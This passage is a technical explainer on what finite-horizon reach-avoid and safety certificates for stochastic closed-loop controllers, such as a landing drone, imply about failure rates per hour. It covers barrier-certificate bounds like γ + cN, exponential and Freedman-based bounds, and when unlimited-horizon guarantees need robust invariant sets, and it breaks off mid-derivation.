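# Converting finite-horizon reach-avoid probabilities into failure rates per hour

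## What does a certificate of 0.99 over 100 steps say?

A neural network controller steers a physical system by reading its state, such as position, speed or temperature, and returning a command to the motors, rudder or brakes. The command changes the state, the network reads the new state, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. Engineers call the controller and the system together a closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robotics as safety-critical fields where such loops are already common.

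People who license or operate machines in those fields usually set limits on failures per hour of operation or per occasion of use. Most of what researchers can prove about neural controllers concerns a different quantity, the probability that the closed loop gets through a fixed and rather short number of time steps, such as "0.99 over 100 steps". Whether that result can be turned into a meaningful hourly figure depends on what exactly the 0.99 refers to, even though the conversion seems to need only one division.

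### The model and its sets

The proofs concern a mathematical model that advances in discrete steps. Write x_k for the state at step k, u_k for the controller's command and w_k for a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Then

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), with u_k = π(x_k),

where f stands for the physics and π for the controller. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, call f, π and the probability distribution of the disturbances, taken together, a stochastic feedback loop. One starting state can lead to many different paths, depending on the disturbances, and the model gives every set of paths a probability.

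Someone then has to define four sets of states. The safe set contains the states the system may occupy, and the unsafe set contains those that count as failure. The initial set, X0, contains the starting states the proof must cover. The target set contains the states the system is meant to reach. The horizon N is the number of steps the proof covers; if each step lasts Δt seconds, that is N × Δt seconds. One run of N steps is called a window.

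In the running example, a window has N = 100 steps of Δt = 0.1 s, so it lasts 10 seconds. The certified reach-avoid probability is 0.99. The system could be a delivery drone that must land on a pad without hitting a wall.

### Unsafe, or only late

The safety probability is the probability that the state stays in the safe set at every step from 0 to N. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the state gets to the target set within N steps without first entering the unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must reach its destination without leaving its lane. Akinwande and colleagues, who work with bounded disturbances and no probabilities, write "reach" and "avoid" as two separate conditions. A reach-avoid probability folds both into one number, and it scores some paths differently from a safety probability:

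| What happens within the 100 steps | Safety | Reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stays safe and reaches the target | success | success |
| Stays safe, does not reach the target in time | success | failure |
| Enters the unsafe set before reaching the target | failure | failure |
| Reaches the target, then enters the unsafe set | failure | success |

The missing 0.01 in the example is hard to interpret because it can include paths that are late but safe. A drone still hovering intact a metre above the pad after 10 seconds counts against the 0.99 exactly as much as one that has flown into a wall. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) defines the probability by working backwards from the end of the horizon. A state in the target set scores 1, a state in the unsafe set scores 0, and a state that is safe but outside the target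 when the steps run out also scores 0. Any other state gets the expected score of the state that follows it. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) sets no time limit but groups the outcomes in the same way, assigning an infinite arrival time both to a path that leaves the safe set before arriving and to one that stays safe for ever but never arrives.

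The harmless share of the missing probability can be large. Mazouz and colleagues tested a linearised aircraft model, also with steps of 0.1 s, and used one family of certificates to prove reach-avoid probabilities of at least 0.55 within 10 steps, 0.82 within 20 and 0.99 within 30. A longer horizon can never lower the true reach-avoid probability, since it gives the aircraft more time to arrive. (It can never raise a safety probability.) For the same model they also proved a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.98 with no time limit. If that bound holds, the aircraft enters the unsafe set before arriving with probability at most 0.02. So at most 0.02 of the 0.45 missing at 10 steps can come from entering the unsafe set, and the rest comes from late arrival or slack in the proof.

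The running example has no such second bound. Its 0.01 might be all collision, all lateness or any mixture, so anyone who needs a failure figure has to use all of it, p = 0.01, as the certified upper bound on the probability of failure in one window. This may overstate the danger considerably.

The 0.01 may also undercount the danger. The reach-avoid condition lapses at the first arrival, so a drone that touches the pad after 4 seconds and tips off it after 6 counts as a success. The 0.01 therefore limits the danger before arrival, not over the full 10 seconds, unless the system stops when it arrives or somebody has proved separately that it stays safe there. Undercounting is the worse of the two errors for anyone who wants an hourly failure rate, because it makes the system look safer than it is.

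### A lower bound, for every start, in a model

The 0.99 is a lower bound on the true probability. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that exact computation is intractable for systems of this kind, so researchers look for bounds instead. They search for a certificate, a function of the state whose expected change from step to step limits the probability of failure. How far the true probability lies above the bound depends a good deal on how hard they searched. Žikelić and colleagues report bounds of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4% on three benchmark tasks with no time limit on arrival. These were the highest thresholds at which their search succeeded within three hours of computation.

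Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, show how much the bound can depend on the search for a certificate. For one linear system, a polynomial certificate of degree 4 gave a lower bound on safety of 0.691, degree 8 gave 0.975, degree 15 gave 0.99976, and a neural network certificate gave 0.99997. In terms of p, this is a drop from 0.31 to 0.00003, a factor of about ten thousand, for the same system. The aircraft studied by Mazouz and colleagues reached its target in 99% of simulations, yet a single polynomial certificate over 20 steps gave a lower bound of 0.00, which holds for any system.

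Any hourly failure rate calculated from p inherits this looseness. At best it is an upper bound on the risk, and a difference between two controllers' certified p may reflect only how tight their proofs are. Upper bounds on the probability of success would help, since a narrow gap between the upper and lower bounds would give a close estimate of the true value. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) pursues both kinds of bound, but many certificates provide only the lower one.

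The bound also holds for each state in X0 separately, including the worst. Xue and Ong explain that sensor noise and similar effects leave the actual starting state uncertain, so the guarantee has to hold wherever in the set the system starts. The 0.99 is therefore not an average over starting states, and the drone may do much better from most of them. The certificate gives no bound for a start outside X0, even one just outside it.

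Finally, the 0.99 is proved for f, π and a disturbance distribution, not for the drone itself. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) observe that model-based certificates assume fully known dynamics and a fully known disturbance distribution, but that in many applications engineers have only samples of the disturbances. Their method uses such samples, so its guarantee has two probabilities: with confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The bound can be false if the draw is unlucky, and the method still needs the exact f. Žikelić and colleagues remark that models of real systems are usually imperfect approximations built from observed data. The 0.01 doesn't include failures that the model omits, such as a worn rotor or a software crash.

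### Rates, frequencies and demands

Reliability engineers use several quantities that a layman might call "the failure rate", and p divided by 10 seconds is not necessarily any of them.

In the strict sense, a failure rate is conditional on survival. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it roughly as the probability that an item that has not failed up to time t fails in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval, as the length shrinks to zero. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), a guide from an industry group for functional safety, illustrates why the condition matters with human mortality. In its example, a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 0.02. Over 70 years that adds up to 1.4, which cannot be a probability. The sum is invalid because each year's risk applies only to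 someone still alive at the start of that year.

Failure frequency omits this condition. It is the mean number of failures per unit of time for an item that returns to service after each failure, and Electropedia lists the term as another name for "failure intensity". It can exceed one per hour. But the definition applies only if somebody restores the item, and a drone that has hit a wall does not fail again within the hour.

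Then there is the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the controller must perform its task. Time does not enter into it. The entry *Failure Due to Demand* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary that takes its definition from an ISO technical report, compares it to throwing a die: the chance of a 2 is one in six, and depends on the throw and not on how long anyone waited before it. A diesel engine that jams on starting is a practical case. (The similar phrase "probability of failure on demand" has a meaning of its own in functional safety standards. It denotes unavailability, which, according to the IADC Lexicon's *Probability of Failure on Demand PFD*, also includes failures that happened before the demand came.)

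According to Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017), the term is often used more loosely than in these definitions to mean an average rate over some period, and distance or number of cycles may replace time as the unit where that suits the application better.

Dividing 0.01 by 10 seconds gives 0.001 per second, which is an average over the window and doesn't show when the failures occur. If all the risk is in the first step, because a few starts go wrong at once, the failure rate is about 0.1 per second for a tenth of a second and zero afterwards. If the risk is spread evenly, the rate stays near 0.001 per second throughout. If it all comes at touchdown, the rate is zero until the very end. The same certificate is compatible with all three cases. To read the average as a failure frequency, one would have to know how many windows an hour contains and who restores the drone after a failure. The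 quantity p is closest to a probability per demand, provided that one window is one demand, and that interpretation requires no division.

### Ten seconds into an hour

An hour contains 360 consecutive 10-second windows. With a failure probability of 0.01 per window, that gives 360 × 0.01 = 3.6 expected failures per hour.

A calculation that looks more careful assumes a constant failure rate λ, so the probability of surviving t seconds is e^(−λt). Setting e^(−10λ) equal to 0.99 gives λ = −ln(0.99)/10 s, or 0.001005 per second, which is 3.62 per hour. The two answers differ by only half a per cent because −ln(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + …, and the terms after the first are small when p is 0.01. Their agreement isn't evidence for either, because both are calculated from the same probability and duration.

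Four things are missing from both calculations, and any of them can change the answer a great deal.

The certificate does not specify where the system will be after step 100. The bound applies to a further window only if that window starts inside X0, and the certificate does not guarantee that the state returns there. Success may even rule this out, because Xue and Ong define the initial set to exclude the target set. When the system reaches the target, it is therefore in a state that their certificate does not cover as a start.

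The calculations also leave out what happens after the drone lands. It may switch off on the pad, take off again under the same controller, or hand over to another controller that has no certificate.

The hourly failure rate also depends on how often the window occurs. If the drone lands twice an hour, each time from a state in X0, the expected number of failures before touchdown is at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per hour, which is 180 times lower than the 3.6 that plain division gives for the same certificate.

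The last is whether the windows share causes of failure. Over a whole hour, the exponential formula is equivalent to raising 0.99 to the 360th power, which is valid only if surviving one window doesn't change the chance of surviving the next. A miscalibrated altimeter, or a gale that lasts all afternoon, affects every window in the hour.

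## Why does the certified bound weaken as the horizon grows?

At 0.1 seconds per step, an hour of flight is 36,000 steps. The standard proof method works for any number of steps N, so a single certificate could cover the whole hour without joining 360 windows. But the certified probability of safety falls as N grows, often to zero within minutes of operating time. Part of this fall is real, because a machine exposed to random disturbances for longer has more chances to fail, and the rest comes from the proof.

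Only the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid probability weakens this way, so from here on the 0.01 in the running example is the risk of hitting a wall and excludes the risk of arriving late.

### From four conditions to γ + cN

The certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state, roughly a danger score. It has to meet four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≤ γ for every x in the initial set X0.
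- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set.
- E[B(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x] ≤ B(x) + c for every x in the safe set.

The starting value γ is the highest score at which a run may begin, and the per-step allowance c is the most the expected score may rise in one step.

To get from these conditions to a probability, follow one path of the closed loop and freeze it at the moment it enters the unsafe set. (Freezing makes no difference to whether the path has failed.) For k = 0, 1, …, N define

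M_k = B(x_k) + (N − k)c.

The second term is the allowance for the steps still to come. While the path is safe, the fourth condition gives

E[M_{k+1} | the past] ≤ B(x_k) + c + (N − k − 1)c = M_k.

On a frozen path, B stays constant and the second term shrinks, so M cannot rise there either. M is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. M is also nonnegative up to step N because both of its terms are.

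Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative supermartingale M reaches a level λ > 0 with probability at most E[M_0]/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with one penny, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a pound. If the chance were higher, the gambler's expected holding could rise above one penny, which is impossible in fair or unfavourable games.

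Here M starts at B(x_0) + cN, which is at most γ + cN. A path that fails at some step up to N has B ≥ 1 there, and so M ≥ 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the linear bound:

P(failure within N steps) ≤ γ + cN.

The same formula can be derived in other ways. In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake freeze the path in the same way but look only at the expected score at the end of the window. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) work backwards from the last step and show that with j steps left, the probability of failure is at most B(x) + jc.

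N does not appear in any of the four conditions, so once we have a suitable B, the same γ and c give a bound for every horizon without further computation.

Harold Kushner developed bounds of this kind in the 1960s, long before neural controllers, in papers and in the 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, obtain their main discrete-time theorem as an immediate corollary of one in the book's third chapter. According to Steinhardt and Tedrake, Kushner did not provide a general algorithm for finding B. They credit Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas with the first one they knew of, in 2004, but it required c = 0. This is a severe restriction because no such certificate exists on a bounded set where the noise never dies out, as Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) note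 in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*. Steinhardt and Tedrake allowed a positive c, called the resulting functions c-martingales, and searched for them by computer. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2012, and most later work on finite horizons builds on it.

The argument does not apply to reaching a target. A supermartingale gives an upper bound on a probability, whereas a reach-avoid guarantee needs a lower bound on the probability of success. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, obtain a lower bound by reversing the inequalities and adding conditions on the target and unsafe sets. Such bounds can rise with the horizon, and *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* gives some that do for continuous-time systems. In a one-dimensional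 test over 100 time units, the best of these bounds was 0.995, and nearly all of a million simulated paths reached the target.

### One bad state sets the allowance for all

The allowance c has to hold at every safe state, including states that the system hardly ever visits. Let d(x) be the expected change in B over one step from state x, with d = 0 on a frozen path. Then the expected score after N steps is exactly

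E[B(x_N)] = B(x_0) + E[d(x_0)] + E[d(x_1)] + … + E[d(x_{N−1})].

Each term is an average over the states the system may occupy at that step. The linear bound replaces each average with c, which must be at least the largest value of d in the safe set.

Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrate the problem with a point on a line that moves at each step by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, the point starts between −0.25 and 0.25, and the horizon is 10 steps. An obvious choice for B is 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones. Its starting value is 0, which is ideal, but a point at the edge of the safe set leaves it on the next step with probability one half. So c = 0.5, and the bound on the probability of failure within 10 steps is 10 × 0.5 = 5. A point starting at 0.25, however, is 7.5 standard deviations from the nearer edge, and its chance of crossing that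 edge in one step is below one in a trillion.

A smoother B, which begins to rise well before the edge, gives a better bound because it lowers c, although it also raises γ. With polynomials of degree 4, the search proved a safety probability of at least 0.8275, and degree 12 raised this to 0.8386. The true value is 0.9884, so the best certificate bounds the risk at 0.16 when it is really about 0.012. Degree 16 brought no further improvement, so a longer search over polynomials would probably not have closed the gap. Dividing the safe set into cells of width 0.02 and taking the worst case within each cell separately gave a much better bound of 0.975. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes a fine grid computationally infeasible for a drone with a dozen of them.

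Uncertainty about the disturbances makes c even larger. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, study systems with both random inputs and inputs that an imagined adversary picks from a known range. In their water-tank example, rainfall is random, but monthly demand may take any value in an interval. To bound the risk that the tank runs dry, the proof has to assume the highest demand every month.

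### How much of the growth is real

Sometimes the bound weakens almost entirely because the true probability of failure rises with the horizon. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) describes a system whose next state is the controller's command plus a normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation 1, and which fails if the state leaves the interval from −1 to 1. Even with the best command, which is always zero, the system has about a 0.317 probability of failing at each step. The probability of surviving N steps is therefore 0.683 to the power N, which tends to zero as N grows, so any valid lower bound on it must also tend to zero.

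Even here the linear bound is too high. The function that is 0 on safe states and 1 elsewhere has γ = 0 and c = 0.317. Using the worst-case c adds no error, since every safe state has the same probability of failing at the next step. Yet after four steps γ + cN is 1.27, while the true probability of failure is 0.78, because the formula adds c at every step for all paths, including those that have already failed.

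The true failure probability can almost stop growing while a linear bound with positive c keeps increasing. In an example from Chen and colleagues, each step multiplies the state by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. The system starts at −0.9 and fails if it leaves the interval from −1 to 1. The exact probability of failure within 50 steps is 0.2321. The first step accounts for 0.194 of this, which can be calculated from the range of the factor. Paths that survive the first few steps mostly shrink towards zero, where the disturbance has almost no effect, so another 50 steps would add very little to the failure probability.

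For realistic systems nobody knows the exact answer, and separating the two kinds of growth takes a second, tighter proof. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, supply several such pairs. Their alternative to a fixed B is a separate function for each number of steps remaining, B(x, i), with its own allowance β_i, so that cN gives way to the sum β_1 + … + β_N. If each function equalled the true probability of failing in the remaining i steps, every allowance would be zero and the bound would be exact. For a model of predator and prey populations they report:

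| Steps | Fixed: γ | Fixed: cN | Fixed: safety at least | Time-varying: safety at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The true risk over 20 steps is at most about 0.01 (last column), so almost all of the certified bound's fall from 0.95 to 0.49 comes from looseness in the proof.

More than two thirds of the gap between 0.49 and 0.99 comes from the search for a 20-step certificate rather than from the longer horizon. The certificate found for 10 steps has γ = 0.011 and c = 0.0072. Its conditions do not depend on N, so it is also valid for 20 steps, where it gives 0.011 + 20 × 0.0072 = 0.155 and therefore a safety probability of at least 0.845. The separate search for 20 steps returned a much worse function. Readers can check this because the paper lists γ and cN in separate columns.

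Bounds from time-varying certificates can also be loose. For an oscillator without obstacles, Mazouz and colleagues report a safety probability of at least 0.40 over 10 steps and at least 0.99 over 15. The true safety probability can't rise with the horizon, so the 10-step bound must be very loose.

An upper bound on the safety probability proves that some of the risk is real. For another population model, over 50 steps, *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* proves a safety probability of at most 0.8202, and so a risk of at least 0.1798. An earlier condition, which required the certificate to be bounded, gave an upper bound of 0.9445, and so a risk of at least 0.0555. Simulation gave a safety probability of 0.8141.

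A linear bound stays useful over longer horizons if the search can find a smaller c. Steinhardt and Tedrake certified a pendulum, balanced upright, for an hour of operation at 0.01 seconds per step, which is 360,000 steps. For a fairly large region of starting states, they showed that the probability of tilting more than 30 degrees was below one in a thousand, which required c to be below three in a billion. They estimated the true probability, for a linearised model, at closer to 10⁻¹⁰. They considered the bound close enough for practical purposes, since a robot designer mostly wants to know from which states the machine has, say, a 99% chance of success. But the bound is about ten million times their estimate, and that gap matters a great deal to someone who needs an hourly failure rate.

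In the same paper's rimless wheel example, the bound's per-step term overstates the long-run failure rate by a factor of roughly 25. A rimless wheel is a set of spokes rolling downhill, a common toy model of walking, and it fails when it stops. If the wheel starts at its steady speed, where γ = 0, and the noise is approximated, the linear bound reaches 50% after 12,647 impacts, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per impact. A fine discretisation of the model gives an average time to failure of 643,600 impacts, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per impact.

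In principle, all of this slack can be avoided. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a suitable certificate always exists for a continuous-time system that meets its safety requirement with a strict margin, and that the certificate can be a polynomial. That polynomial can still be hard to find, as the predator–prey search shows.

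### Bounds that level off

The linear bound passes 1 sooner or later whenever c is positive, and beyond that point it is worthless. Santoyo and colleagues replace the fourth condition by one in which the permitted rise depends on the current score:

E[B(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x] ≤ B(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ β < 1.

Three cases follow, for γ below 1:

| Constants | Bound on failure within N steps |
|---|---|
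| α = 1 | γ + βN |
| α > 1 and αβ/(α − 1) ≤ 1 | 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)^N |
| α > 1 and αβ/(α − 1) > 1 | γα^(−N) + (1 − α^(−N)) · αβ/(α − 1) |

With α = 1, this is the linear bound again, with β in place of c. With α > 1, dividing by α lowers the score and adding β raises it, and the two effects cancel when the score is αβ/(α − 1). If this level is above 1, where failure begins, the bound moves from γ towards it and eventually passes 1. If the level is at or below 1, the bound approaches 1 without reaching it.

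The formula 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)^N has a simple reading. A fraction γ fails at the start, and of those still running a fraction β fails at each step. Writing (1 − β)^N as e^(−λN), with λ = −ln(1 − β), turns it into the survival formula for a constant failure rate of λ per step. (Whether the system itself has a constant rate is a separate question.) Expanding the power gives

1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)^N = γ + (1 − γ)(Nβ − N(N − 1)β²/2 + …),

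and when γ and Nβ are both small, everything after γ + βN is negligible. The linear bound is the first-order version of a constant rate. Steinhardt and Tedrake concede as much, remarking that Kushner's result had the correct exponential form and theirs did not.

For the system with a 0.317 chance of failure at every step, the exponential formula with γ = 0 and β = 0.317 is exact. In general, though, it requires more of B than the linear bound does. Chen and colleagues show that in this case one may replace α by 1/(1 − β), and the condition then becomes

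E[B(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x] ≤ B(x) + β(1 − B(x)).

The permitted rise in the score B has to shrink in proportion to B's distance from 1. A certificate that meets only the constant allowance c may break this condition near the unsafe set, where noise tends to push B upwards. A published c therefore can't be used in the exponential formula without first checking that the certificate meets the condition.

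Chen and colleagues also relax the conditions. The proof requires the bound to be at least 1 on unsafe states at every intermediate time, which earlier work ensured by restricting α and β. They observe that the relevant expression either only rises or only falls over the window, so checking its two ends is enough. For the system with the random factor between −1.5 and 0.5, the relaxed conditions gave tighter bounds than the older ones with α ≥ 1. For a random walk over 20 steps, both sets of conditions gave the same bounds.

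### Bounds that use the size of the jumps

Ville's inequality uses only the expected value of the score. A system that jitters slightly around its course and one that makes rare, violent jumps can have the same γ and c. Cosner and colleagues bring in this missing information. They work with a function h that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside, such as the distance to the nearest wall, and require either that its expected value falls by at most c per step or that it keeps at least a fraction α of its value, with α between 0 and 1. After K steps this leaves a margin

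λ = h(x_0) − cK, or λ = α^K h(x_0).

If h never exceeds some h_max, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of failure by 1 − λ/h_max. Setting B = 1 − h/h_max recovers the linear and exponential bounds.

Their new bound rests on an inequality due to Freedman. It needs no upper limit on h. Instead it assumes that h never lands more than δ below its expected value in one step, and that its variance per step is at most σ². The probability of failure is then at most

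(ξ²/(r + ξ²))^(r + ξ²) · e^r, where r = λ/δ and ξ² = σ²K/δ².

The paper compares the two bounds over a range of σ and λ, with h_max = 10, δ = 1 and K = 100. At λ = 5, for example, Ville's inequality gives 0.5 whatever the variance, while Freedman's gives 0.0032 for σ = 0.1 and 0.63 for σ = 0.5. Freedman's bound is therefore more than 150 times tighter when the jitter is small, but looser when the jitter is large.

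The Freedman bound grows nonlinearly with the horizon, which matters for any conversion to hours. Suppose σ = 0.1 and c is so small that λ is still about 5 after 400 steps. The bound is then 0.10, about 32 times its value at 100 steps. Scaling the 100-step figure linearly would give 0.013, which is not a certified bound. A certificate of 0.99 over 100 steps that rests on Freedman's inequality therefore has no meaningful per-step rate, and a longer horizon requires evaluating the formula again. With the constant allowance c, both bounds reach 1 at the same horizon, when cK equals h(x_0).

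*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another bound of this kind for cases where an earlier bound over K steps is too conservative. The new bound uses information about the tails of the jump distribution.

### Two certificates with the same 0.01

Suppose the drone's 0.01 over 100 steps comes from the linear bound. Many pairs of γ and c add up to it. Here are two, one with most of its risk in the steps and one with nearly all of it in the start:

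| | Step-heavy | Start-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value γ | 0.002 | 0.0099 |
| Per-step allowance c | 0.00008 | 0.000001 |
| Bound after 100 steps (10 seconds) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bound after 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 0.082 | 0.0109 |
| Bound after 36,000 steps (1 hour) | above 1 | 0.0459 |
| Growth of the bound per hour | 2.88 | 0.036 |
| Time until the bound reaches 1 | 21 minutes | 27.5 hours |

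The two certificates look the same when stated as "0.99 over 100 steps". Over an hour of continuous flight from one start, the start-heavy certificate still guarantees a 95% chance of survival, but the step-heavy one guarantees nothing because its bound on the failure probability passes 1 after 12,475 steps. The step-heavy bound grows 80 times as fast. Dividing 0.01 by 10 seconds gives 3.6 per hour for both certificates because it counts γ every 10 seconds, although γ enters the bound only once per start.

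If the step-heavy certificate also met the stricter condition for the exponential formula, with β = 0.00008, its bound would stay below 1. The bound would be 0.00995 after 100 steps, 0.63 after 21 minutes and 0.94 after an hour. This is valid but of little use, so most of the difference between the two certificates comes from c rather than the choice of formula.

A solver that minimises γ + 100c may return either certificate, because both give the same value. Santoyo and colleagues minimise γ + β, a heuristic that keeps the computation tractable but that they acknowledge may not be the best. With α = 1, γ + β is 0.00208 for the step-heavy certificate and 0.009901 for the start-heavy one, so minimising it would select the step-heavy certificate, which is useless over an hour. An engineer who needs a bound over hours should minimise γ + cN, with N set to the length of a real mission.

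Published certificates should therefore include separate values for γ and c, along with N and Δt, and specify whether B is fixed or varies with time, because the per-step terms of a time-varying certificate do not extend beyond its own horizon. For a one-dimensional unstable system, Mazouz and colleagues report a time-varying certificate over 5 steps with a starting value of 0.016 and per-step allowances that total 0.00006. Extending those allowances to 15 steps would suggest a risk of about 0.016, but the certificate they computed for 15 steps has a starting value of 0.043. The starting value of a time-varying certificate already contains most of the risk of the steps ahead, so it has to grow with the horizon, and a small total of per-step allowances does not imply a low hourly rate.

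## When can a guarantee cover an unlimited horizon?

If the per-step allowance c is zero, the linear bound γ + cN reduces to γ, so the probability of failing within N steps is at most γ for every N. The probability of ever failing is therefore also at most γ. This is the theorem of Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, which *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) restates for discrete time.

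A drone flying away from a single wall meets the condition. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres, and suppose each step adds 1 m plus a normally distributed disturbance w with standard deviation 1 m. Take B(x) = e^(−2x). The mean of e^(−2w) is e², so

E[B(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x] = e^(−2x) · e^(−2) · e² = B(x).

The expected score never rises, so c = 0. B is at least 1 at and behind the wall, and for a drone that starts at least 3 m away, γ = e^(−6), or about 0.0025. The drone's chance of ever hitting the wall is therefore at most 0.25%, however long it flies, because each step takes it further from the wall on average.

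Few machines have this advantage. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that requiring c = 0 assumes a stable system, and that a suitable function may not exist. A drone in a warehouse or a car in its lane has to stay inside a bounded region, where persistent noise can rule out any useful certificate with c = 0.

### Persistent noise in a bounded safe set

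Suppose that from every safe state the system has at least a fixed chance q > 0 of leaving the safe set within the next m steps. Divide time into blocks of m steps. Whatever safe state the system occupies when a block begins, it survives that block with probability at most 1 − q. Therefore

P(safe for j blocks) ≤ (1 − q)^j,

which tends to zero as j grows. The probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every start, so no certificate with c = 0 can have γ below 1. (The constant function B = 1 still meets all four conditions, but it proves nothing.)

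If the safe set is bounded, additive Gaussian noise always leads to this result. In the example from Cosner and colleagues, the safe set runs from −1 to 1 and the best command is always zero. With m = 1, q is then at least the probability that a disturbance exceeds 1 in either direction, which is positive for any standard deviation σ, not only the example's σ = 1. Mathiesen and colleagues call eventual failure under unbounded noise trivial, and so see no real limitation in studying only finite horizons. Their assumption of a bounded state space matters, because the drone flying away from its wall also has unbounded noise but is not certain to fail.

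How soon the failure comes is another matter. For the best possible controller and steps of 0.1 s:

| σ | Chance of leaving per step | Time by which half of all runs have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.25 | 0.000063 | 18 minutes |
| 0.2 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 hours |
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | about 140 trillion years |

Over an unlimited horizon, the survival probability is zero in every row, but in the last row this has no practical meaning. The zero there depends on disturbances ten standard deviations from the mean, which nobody has measured. If the engineer's model cuts the disturbance off at nine standard deviations, the same system and controller stay safe forever with probability 1. So whether an unlimited guarantee exists may depend on the assumed maximum disturbance, even though that assumption makes almost no difference to the risk in any particular hour.

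Sometimes the assumption is in the definition of the model. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* notes that its set-up implies that the system never leaves its state set, and that this may seem conservative when the noise is unbounded but the state set is bounded. The assumption is false for a drone in Gaussian wind whose state set is the inside of a room, so a guarantee with c = 0 that depends on it does not hold.

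### Sets that no disturbance can leave

Limiting the size of the disturbances does not by itself guarantee safety over an unlimited horizon. For example, suppose a drone has no position control and gusts push it a random distance, uniform between −0.3 m and 0.3 m, at each step. Wherever it starts in the interval from −1 m to 1 m, seven consecutive pushes of more than 0.15 m towards the nearer edge will take it outside. Each such push has probability 1/4, so for m = 7, q is at least (1/4)^7, or about 0.00006, and the drone eventually leaves the interval.

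If we now add a controller that halves the drone's distance from the centre before each push, a drone within 0.6 m of the centre is still within 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 m after the push. The interval from −0.6 to 0.6 m is therefore a robust invariant set, meaning that the system cannot leave it under any disturbance the model allows, so a drone that starts inside it stays safe for ever.

Wu and colleagues prove that an unlimited guarantee is impossible without such a set. Their theorem has four assumptions:

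- The next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance.
- The safe set is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution.
- The disturbances lie in a compact set D, and the distribution has full support on D, so that every neighbourhood of every point in D has positive probability.

Under these assumptions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some safe starting state if and only if the safe set contains a nonempty, compact robust invariant set.

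One direction is immediate, since a system that starts inside a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x. The first two assumptions ensure that V has a maximum v* on the safe set. Suppose v* is positive, and let S be the set of states where V = v*. From a state in S, the average of V over the possible next states (counting unsafe ones as zero) is also v*. Since V is never greater than v*, the next state must also be in S with probability 1. The system therefore stays in S, and so stays safe, forever with probability 1, which means v* = 1.

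No disturbance in D, however rare, can lead out of S. If one did, then by continuity all sufficiently close disturbances would too, because S is closed. Those disturbances have positive probability because the distribution has full support on D, and this contradicts the previous step. S is therefore robustly invariant.

The best starting state therefore has a probability of either 0 or 1 of staying safe for ever. A value such as 0.99 is possible only for other states, from which the system may or may not reach the invariant set. It also follows that whether any unlimited guarantee exists depends on the range D of the disturbances, not on how likely each one is.

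The theorem leads to a method in two stages. In the first, Wu and colleagues look for a robust invariant set. They search for a function v that is negative at every state outside the safe set that the system could reach in one step, and that satisfies

v(f(x, d)) ≥ a · v(x)

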